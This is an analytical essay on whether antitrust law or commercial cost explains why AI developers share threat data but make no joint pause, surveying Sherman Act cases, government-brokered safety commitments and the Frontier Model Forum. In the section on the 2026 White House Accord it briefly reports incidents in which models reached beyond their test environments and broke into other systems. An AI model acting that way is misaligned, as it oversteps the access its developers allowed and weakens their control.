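# What AI developers have and have not coordinated on, and what this shows about antitrust constraints

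## Competition law and the two explanations for missing cooperation

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits what rival companies may agree to do. It matters for AI safety because a few competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, build the most capable AI models. In September 2026, leaders at all four companies backed some version of a slower pace of development. Slowing down together would mean competitors agreeing to hold back a product, and courts treat such agreements more harshly than almost anything else rivals do jointly.

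AI developers share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, takes this as a sign of what rivals can do together. But the companies have no publicly known agreement on the pace of development, such as one to pause together, cap the computing power used in training or align release dates. Four consumers have sued over an alleged agreement of this kind, but according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

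There are two main explanations for why AI developers have not cooperated more. The first is that they would if the law let them, but antitrust risk deters them. Antitrust risk here means the chance of an investigation or lawsuit multiplied by what it would cost. The second is that the law matters little, and companies stop cooperating when a further step would reduce their revenue, market position or valuation. These losses are the step's commercial cost. An exemption from Congress could make a joint pause possible if antitrust risk is the obstacle. If the obstacle is commercial cost, companies still would not pause, and the exemption would leave very large competitors freer to collude.

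### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, makes any contract or conspiracy that restrains trade illegal. Every contract restrains someone, so a literal reading would outlaw most of private contract law. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1978 that the provision "cannot mean what it says", and judges have long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

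A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. Two companies that each decide alone to delay a model have not made one, even if each made a good guess about what the other would do. Felstead points out that courts have refused to treat this kind of tacit coordination as a violation. But a meeting of minds counts as an agreement even without a signed document, and a plaintiff may try to prove one from speeches and posts.

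Once a court finds that there is an agreement, it must choose which rule to apply. Under the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without weighing the justification. Price fixing, dividing up customers or territories, and bare limits on output normally get this treatment, because judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They look at the industry, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. A justification counts under this rule only if it gives reason to think the agreement helps competition.

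The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se, but it did not apply the rule there because a sports league has nothing to sell until its teams agree on some rules. An AI company would have difficulty making the same argument, because it would have to persuade a judge that AI models cannot be sold without a joint pause, and companies already sell them without one.

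Ancillary restraints, which are limits on competition that support a legitimate deal, offer a better route. The idea goes back to an English case of 1711, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court enforced the promise because a bakery is worth more to a buyer if the seller won't open a competing one nearby. US enforcers later described the test in guidelines that they withdrew in December 2024. The restraint must be reasonably related to a joint project that improves efficiency, and reasonably necessary to achieve the project's benefits. Suppose two developers test each other's unreleased models and promise not to use what they learn in their own products. Neither would allow the testing without that promise, so the promise looks ancillary. If they also promise to hold their launches until the spring, they will have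 to explain to a judge why the testing required the delay.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue to enforce antitrust law, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too. Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases and can collect three times their damages. A favorable statement from one agency therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because it doesn't bind the courts or private plaintiffs.

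### The engineers' safety defence

An AI company accused of joining a pause would naturally defend itself on safety grounds. The leading case on that defense is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U.S.* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee, and if the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that price competition would lead engineers to produce cheap, careless designs that would endanger the public.

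The trial court struck down the rule without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to decide. This is the worst part of the decision for an AI company's lawyers, because stronger evidence of danger would not have saved the rule. The justices were willing to assume that competition sometimes produces inferior work, and they accepted that a single client might sensibly care more about quality than price. They still called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition gives people better goods, including safer ones. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people when badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. An industry that believes it should be exempt can ask Congress, which has written exemptions for farm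 cooperatives, insurers and a few others.

The Society's safety argument also required it to concede that its bidding ban restrained competition, because the ban could protect the public only if it kept fees up. A joint pause would raise the same problem, since it protects people only if it holds back models that customers would otherwise have bought.

Still, the opinion permits more than its rhetoric suggests. An engineer who decides on her own not to quote a price until she understands the job breaks no law. The justices noted that courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety when these had no anticompetitive effect and were ancillary to protecting the public. They also left the Society free to propose a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids. The government conceded that engineers could keep lobbying. This matters for AI because rivals who jointly ask for a law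 that slows them all down face much less antitrust risk than rivals who privately agree to slow down. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought the majority went too far. They would have left open whether a court could ever consider benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) suggests that a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause triggered by failed safety tests, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason seems weak, since the people under a collapsing bridge had no contract with the engineer either. The scale of the harm is the real difference, but nothing in the 1978 opinion suggests that a judge should weigh it. Lawyers still treat the question as open. In *AI & Antitrust* (November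 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most antitrust risk

From these rules one can put the kinds of cooperation in order, from the least exposed to the most.

1. Technical threat data, such as signs of an attack, weaknesses in a model and ways to defend against them. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust liability. A report of a dangerous model behaviour that has nothing to do with hacking fits that wording less well.

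2. Joint research and testing, including cross-lab evaluation, in which one developer examines a rival's model with the rival's consent. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees qualifying research ventures the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The risk goes up when the model is unreleased, because a tester may learn what a rival plans to sell and when.

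3. Common standards. The same statute gives standards bodies rule-of-reason treatment. Much depends on what the standard does. If it fixes how to measure a model's skill at hacking, it restrains little. If no signatory may release a model until it passes, the standard starts to work like an agreement about output.

4. Agreed timing or output: a joint pause, a compute cap, shared release dates. The 1993 statute leaves out agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of products, and a court may apply the per se rule. How exposed a pause is depends on its design, but every version that binds rivals to each other belongs at this end.

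Practising lawyers draw roughly the same line. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026), a law-firm note, treats threat indicators, vulnerabilities and incident reports as safe subjects for collaboration, and release timing, training investment, technical standards and the pace of innovation as riskier ones. The law firm Holland & Knight observes that a promise to slow down collectively looks very different to a court from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Felstead, who wants more legal protection for safety work, concedes that most of it would probably survive a challenge today. The ranking is therefore fairly solid for the safest and riskiest kinds of cooperation, but the cases in between depend on the details of arrangements that few outsiders have seen.

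### The case for each explanation

The antitrust explanation can hold even if a joint pause would be legal, because a cautious company lawyer could be enough to prevent one. As Felstead describes it, the lawyer would ask whether the company wants years of litigation, with triple damages, follow-on class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who would not be bound by any federal promise. The features that make a pause work also make it riskier legally, since commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating all help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague pause would be easier to defend in court, but it would not be effective.

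The companies' statements fit this account. Anthropic had asked the US government for antitrust clarity as early as 2024. In 2026 its research arm wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss joint limits on pace. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours. Eight days later the press was reporting a lawsuit, which shows that the legal risk is real whatever the outcome. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit's theory of harm is that a slowdown shortchanges paying subscribers.

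The commercial explanation is that developers don't cooperate because they fear losing market position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and a strong argument supports them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter asking every developer to pause large training runs for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Antitrust law did not prevent a pause, because any company could have stopped alone. Each had reason to fear that it would lose market position if the others carried on.

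The same argument explains why the companies keep talking about the law. If Congress is unlikely to grant a waiver, a company risks almost nothing by asking for one, and it looks responsible in the meantime. There are easier ways to find out what the law allows. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, says that AI firms do not need to coordinate to sell safe products.

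A little notation helps to pin down the disagreement. Let *B* be what a company thinks a joint step is worth to it, counting safety, reputation and anything else. Let *L* be the antitrust risk and *C* the commercial cost. The company takes part when

*B* > *L* + *C*.

According to the antitrust explanation, *B* for a joint pause is greater than *C* but less than *L* + *C*, so removing *L* would change the decision. According to the commercial explanation, *B* is already less than *C*, so removing *L* would make no difference, even if *L* is large. Both sides can therefore agree that the lawyers are worried but disagree about whether that worry affects the decision.

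The two explanations imply different behavior. If antitrust risk is decisive, companies should be willing to take expensive safety steps that involve no agreement with a rival, or only one that the law clearly permits. They should also use existing legal protection, ask for more in specific terms, and cooperate more deeply once they get it. If commercial cost is decisive, companies should abandon joint work as it becomes more expensive, even where no lawyer objects. After an antitrust waiver, they would hold meetings and issue declarations but release models on much the same schedule as before. The stronger version of the commercial explanation, in which legal risk hardly matters, also implies that companies will take inexpensive joint steps even when their lawyers are nervous about them.

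A company's willingness to pause alone is an imperfect test of its willingness to pause with its rivals. Pausing alone lets rivals get ahead, so a company that refuses to do it might still sincerely be ready to pause if the others did too.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that joint pacing would benefit established developers by protecting them from newcomers. If so, *C* for a joint pause could be small or even negative, since companies that hold back output together may gain from it. Commercial interests would then not explain the missing pause, because the companies would have strong business reasons to agree and the law would be stopping them, as Congress intended. Critics cannot easily claim both that a pause would cost the companies too much for them to mean it and that the same pause is a cartel they would profit from. Which claim is closer to the truth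 probably depends on whether developers outside the agreement, abroad or working on freely downloadable models, could catch up while it lasted.

### Why the plain pattern settles so little

AI developers commonly cooperate on threat data, cooperate less on testing, and do not cooperate on the pace of development. This pattern fits both antitrust risk and commercial cost as explanations, because cooperation falls as both rise. Limits on output carry the most legal exposure and, assuming for now the more common view that a joint pause would be expensive, are also the most expensive step.

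Ranking most kinds of cooperation by legal risk gives a similar order to ranking them by how much money they would cost developers, and this is hardly a coincidence. Courts treat limits on output so harshly because output is what customers pay for, which is also why such limits cost the seller money. Sharing threat data is legally safe largely because nobody competes by selling it.

To get anywhere one has to look for steps where the two come apart.

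| | Commercial cost low | Commercial cost high |
|---|---|---|
| **Antitrust risk low** | Sharing technical threat data. Both explanations predict cooperation. | A lawful joint test that delays a valuable release. The antitrust explanation predicts cooperation, the commercial one predicts refusal. |
| **Antitrust risk high** | A shared promise not to release a kind of model nobody planned to sell. The antitrust explanation predicts refusal, the bolder commercial one predicts cooperation. | A joint pause. Both explanations predict refusal. |

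The top left and bottom right cells, where risk and cost are both low or both high, are consistent with either explanation. In the mixed cells, what a company does favours one explanation over the other. If a company refuses to cooperate when risk is low and cost is high, cost is enough by itself to stop cooperation. If it refuses when risk is high and cost is low, the law is enough by itself. Both can be true, in which case a waiver would remove only one of the two obstacles to a joint pause.

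Placing a case in the grid takes some judgement, because companies publish neither their legal advice nor their estimates of lost revenue. The cost and legal risk of a step have to be estimated without relying on whether companies took it. Inferring that a step was expensive because nobody took it would make the explanation circular.

### How far one observation should move belief

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, 50% each, and leaves every other possibility aside. She learns that the developers have no joint pause. Say the chance of this is 95% if the antitrust explanation is true and 90% if the commercial one is. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each starting probability by the chance of what she saw, and then rescale so that the two add up to one:

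0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the antitrust explanation

0.50 × 0.90 = 0.450 for the commercial explanation

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.450) ≈ 0.51

Her estimate has risen only from 50% to 51%, so the most conspicuous fact in the debate is almost no evidence for either explanation.

Now suppose she learns instead that a company turned down a joint safety test that its lawyers had cleared but that would have delayed a valuable product. Say the chance of such a refusal is 80% under the commercial explanation and 20% under the antitrust one. Multiplying each by her starting belief of 50% gives 0.40 and 0.10, so her belief in the commercial explanation rises to 80%. That is a large change for one event, but it is not proof. If she had begun 90% sure of the antitrust explanation, she would still be 69% sure of it afterwards.

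The result depends entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities, which people will dispute in real cases. Five companies that all fail to sign the same pause agreement are responding to the same conditions, so together they amount to little more than one observation.

### Other causes that would leave the same record

The example covered only antitrust risk and commercial cost. This is a major limitation, because at least three other causes could have produced the record with little contribution from either.

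One explanation for the missing cooperation is that the companies cannot check on each other. A pause is worth joining only if each participant can confirm that the others have stopped, and training takes place on private computers in private buildings. Anthropic's conditions for a pause, which Felstead sets out, include the participation of several developers in several countries, each able to verify the rest, and agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Sharing threat data doesn't require such verification, because a company that receives a report of a flaw can test it. The difficulty of verification therefore also predicts that companies will share threat data but not coordinate on a pause. An antitrust exemption would not solve this problem, though it might make it easier for rivals to work on it together.

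The companies may also disagree about the danger. They can easily agree that a stolen model or a working attack is bad, but it is much harder to agree that the next model is too risky to train, or what exactly to limit. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed, among other things, a pause of 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a new model to develop its successor. The same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Both proposals appear in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. They overlap, but the companies would still have to negotiate a great deal before they had a text to sign. Each company may also think it is more careful than its rivals, and conclude that it is safest if it stays ahead.

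Cooperation also faces government opposition. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects large companies of wanting rules that keep smaller ones out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology firms. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture". Officials also have to consider that the United States could lose its lead over China if it slows down.

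This opposition is different from antitrust risk, although the two overlap in Ferguson's case because the agency he runs can sue. An official can block a slowdown without threatening a lawsuit, by refusing to write the law, declining to mediate, or signaling that the government wants its companies to go faster. A developer that gives way to such pressure would do so even if Section 1 did not exist.

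## Commitments brokered by governments

Governments have repeatedly persuaded rival AI developers to sign the same safety commitments. A company that makes a promise at the president's invitation would seem less likely to face a government antitrust suit than one that makes the same promise privately to a competitor. So if antitrust risk is what stops developers from agreeing on expensive safety measures, one might expect these commitments to include them.

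The table lists the main commitments brokered by governments. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

| Instrument | Who signed | Who held back | Main promises | Who sets the limits | If a company breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | No public refusals | Test models before release, share information on risks, protect model weights, report publicly | Each company | No penalty, no monitoring |
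| Testing agreements with the UK and US institutes, from November 2023 | Several developers in the UK; Anthropic and OpenAI in the US (August 2024) | No public refusals, but slow take-up | Let government staff test models, including before release | Nobody: the agreements contain no limit on release | No penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | No public refusals | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above a threshold | Each company, with outside input | No penalty |
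| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | More than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Meta refused; xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the safety chapter | Assess and reduce severe risks, report incidents, document models, respect copyright | Each company, under review by the European Commission | Fines for breaching the law behind the code |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Each company | No penalty |

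### The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-made images and sound. Finally, they promised to report publicly on their models, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

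None of these commitments limits how fast a company trains models, and the only condition on release is that testing comes first. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released. The September version changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in material each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

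The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), while Apple came last with 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Some of that gap may exist because a few of the later signatories build few models of their own and so had little to test or guard.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34.4% and half scored zero. Antitrust law can't explain either result, because securing weights and paying outsiders to report flaws don't require a company to agree on anything with a competitor.

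Commercial cost might explain these scores, but so might secrecy. The study measured what companies disclosed, and a careful company may not want to describe how it protects its most valuable files. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the scores on bug rewards, which attract nobody unless people know about them. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also advertises the models.

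Nine of the sixteen companies had shared information with other companies, but only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shared it with the government. A company worried mainly about antitrust law should prefer to share with the government, since telling an agency about a danger is legally much safer than telling a rival. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues counted sharing with the government only if the information was not already public. Still, it gives little sign that antitrust concerns determined whom companies shared information with.

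### The Seoul promise not to build

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they planned to stay below them. They also made the most demanding commitment in any of these documents, which was, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

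This sounds like a conditional pause with sixteen signatures, but the details make it much weaker. Let *T* be the threshold a company has chosen and *R* its own estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. The company promises to go ahead only if

*R* < *T*.

A signatory can satisfy this promise by improving its safeguards, as intended, but also by estimating *R* more generously or raising *T*. Signatories are supposed to define their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they arrived at them, but no outsider has to approve the result. They may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

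The thresholds that companies later wrote differ a good deal. Meta's framework of February 2025 calls for stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe on its list and Meta cannot reduce the risk. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's threshold therefore depends partly on competition, which a fear of losing ground would explain and which has nothing to do with antitrust law.

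A company can hold a model back on its own judgement. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) relays a BBC report that OpenAI cancelled a model's release the day before the White House Accord because of safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether the Seoul promise influenced that decision, which OpenAI could also have made if the Seoul meeting had never happened.

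Self-set thresholds also keep the antitrust risk low. If the sixteen companies had agreed on a single threshold, a plaintiff could have accused them of jointly deciding which products may reach the market. Because each chose its own, there is no common limit on output to challenge, and each company's promise holds whatever the others do. This arrangement also suits the companies commercially, since none has to accept a limit it would not have picked for itself. Legal caution and commercial interest would both have favored this wording, so the Seoul text is poor evidence of which one decided it.

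### Government testing and the European code

Government testing is a better case for telling the two apart, because it involves no agreement with a rival. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to do this testing. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had not given the institute pre-release access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the institute's American counterpart. Late that year the two institutes, neither of which can block a release, jointly tested one new model from each company before it came out.

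An agreement of this kind carries almost no antitrust risk, but it has a commercial drawback: government staff see an unreleased product and may find something that delays it. If antitrust risk were what held developers back, most of them would be expected to sign. Wang and colleagues found that only two of their sixteen companies had such agreements with the US institute by the end of 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the fourteen without one. This is weak evidence that commercial concerns matter more than antitrust, because the institute was less than a year old when the first two companies signed and may not have asked everyone.

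More recent US arrangements are harder to judge because parts of them are not public. The Trump administration has a framework for reviewing frontier models, the most capable ones. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked the administration to publish it, arguing that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own rules. The related executive order of June 2026 also provides for classified benchmarks, according to a summary in the AI policy database AGORA (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*). Companies may therefore have accepted more demanding terms that the public has not seen.

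The European Union's Code of Practice goes further than the other texts because it has a law behind it. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that could pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Crossing that threshold triggers paperwork and testing, but the Act does not limit how much computing developers can use. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code, or they can refuse to sign and show compliance by other means.

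Signatories of the safety chapter must write down which risks they will accept and use those criteria to decide whether to develop or sell a model. They report to the Commission's AI Office on each of the riskiest models, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and notify the office of serious incidents within days or weeks. Each company drafts its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but an official can read them and object. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties on which the code is based.

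Two companies openly refused all or part of the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but not those on transparency and copyright. Neither refusal seems motivated by fear of antitrust law, since each company signs the code with the Commission and not with its rivals. Both companies refused duties that would have bound them in practice. Meta had signed the two earlier texts, which carried no penalties.

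### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence) is the most relevant of these documents because it came less than three weeks after Amodei called for joint limits on the pace of development. If the leading developers wanted to agree to a demanding commitment and only antitrust law was stopping them, they could now raise the problem directly with the president.

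The text they signed is one page long. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

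None of these commitments concerns how fast a company trains or releases models. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026), but the text gives no company the right to inspect another. Each company hires its own auditor and need not publish the findings. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney quoted by MercoPress, objected that companies get to "define what counts as safety".

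Even the outside auditor was not new for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluators, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The most specific promise, that models will not hack other systems, also addresses a problem the companies already needed to fix. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

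Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos among the guests who did not sign, but gives no reasons. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul text. The Accord required little of its signatories and carried fairly little legal risk, so both explanations predict that the two companies would sign. Something else must have kept them from signing.

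The Accord has since become somewhat firmer. On 3 December administration officials met the six signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board review by the January date. This was the second meeting between government and industry, and the published deadlines still concerned audits and committees.

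A company that ignores these dates faces no penalty under the Accord, but it could face one under consumer law, because the FTC can sue companies whose public claims mislead customers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation the FTC has opened into several AI developers for unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that falsely claimed to have commissioned an audit would be taking a legal risk, although not an antitrust one.

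### When government involvement protects a company

An invitation from the government does not make an agreement legal. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). During the Depression, small refiners in the Midwest were selling surplus gasoline at very low prices. The big oil companies each chose one or more of these refiners and bought their surplus to keep prices from falling. Federal officials had wanted to stabilise the oil market, and the companies argued that the government had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Court held that even if officials had "winked at" the programme, the companies had no immunity, because they had not followed the formal procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

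The president's signature on the Accord therefore offers some practical protection against antitrust suits but very little legal protection. The administration that hosted the lunch is unlikely to sue over an agreement made there. A later administration could, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even while the current one is in office.

The Accord itself creates little antitrust risk, because controls inside each company do not restrain competition between companies. The riskier clause is the promise to meet regularly and set common standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document contains no single testing method, so the companies still have to develop one. The text allows for governments to turn the measures into law later, but that may not protect the companies' standard-setting, even though antitrust law lets rivals lobby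 together for legislation. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law.

If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days between testing and release, companies that waited would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with each other. The European code gives developers less protection from competition law than such a statute would. EU courts excuse companies from competition law only when legislation leaves them no room to compete, and the code lets each developer choose its own risk criteria. Developers that privately agreed on shared criteria therefore could not claim that the code required it.

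Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act also offers a middle way. The president can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement after finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness for it. A federal official chairs the drafting meetings, and the antitrust agencies are involved. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that stay within the approved terms have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, though they must prove that it applies.

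The government has used its power under section 708 for tanker shipping and, in 2020, to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. Whether a slowdown in AI development would qualify is uncertain, since the statute covers agreements that help provide for the national defence, and officials who fear losing a race with China may think a slowdown would harm it. None of the published American texts invokes section 708. Koenig reports that companies have sought a broad antitrust exemption, which would be unnecessary if an invitation to the White House were enough to protect them from antitrust liability.

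### Whether government talks produced costlier terms

No government-brokered text contains a joint pause, a compute cap or shared release dates. When no law backed the talks, the companies promised things that they could do alone and that several were already doing. The stricter European terms came with a law that also applies to developers who refuse to sign. This fits both explanations, because companies that follow a binding law don't need an agreement with their rivals and don't have to fear that rivals selling in the same market will skip the expense.

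The missing terms may not count against the antitrust explanation, since the governments arguably never asked for them. The Biden White House described its commitments as voluntary, and the Trump White House wanted speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the September lunch as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer that proposed a joint slowdown there would have been asking the president to sign something contrary to his own policy.

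This reply is weaker because officials apparently did not write the Accord and present it to the companies. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support, and he and administration officials helped to shape the text. Industry drafted the text, so it could have asked for more.

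But a draft by one chief executive is weak evidence of what the others would have accepted. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a text that everyone will sign can't be stricter than the least willing signatory allows. Anthropic might have signed something much more demanding with two or three rivals, or the companies that had called for a slower pace might have been relieved not to be asked. The Accord would look the same in either case.

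The other reply is that companies still had reason to fear antitrust liability. Since Socony-Vacuum, any competent antitrust lawyer has known that official encouragement confers no immunity. A government that hosts the talks reduces only the part of the antitrust risk, *L*, that comes from its own enforcers. Private suits remain a threat, and a public signing ceremony may even make them easier to bring, because nobody has to prove that the competitors met. The antitrust explanation therefore never firmly predicted more demanding terms at the White House, and their absence is only weak evidence against it.

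If the chance of seeing no shared limits in these texts is 80% under the antitrust explanation and 90% under the commercial one, someone who initially considered the two equally likely would put the commercial explanation at about 53% after seeing none. The slow take-up of government testing and Meta's refusal of the European code deserve more weight than the absence of shared limits, because companies held back in both cases even though the antitrust risk was low.

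A section 708 agreement would be a much better test. It would bring *L* close to zero for both private and federal suits without changing the lost revenue. If developers still declined to limit training or release, it would be hard to blame antitrust law. No government is publicly known to have offered developers such an agreement.

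## Cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum

AI developers also cooperate without a government convening them, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still its only members in May 2026. SpaceXAI is not a member, although Musk backed a slower pace of development in September 2026. The members set the Forum's agenda, so gaps in its work are harder to attribute to the White House's wishes.

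### Members, money and governance

The Forum is a non-profit business league, a US tax category that includes most trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) names the six board members, four of whom work in policy or public affairs. None of the six has a title that suggests control over training or release dates.

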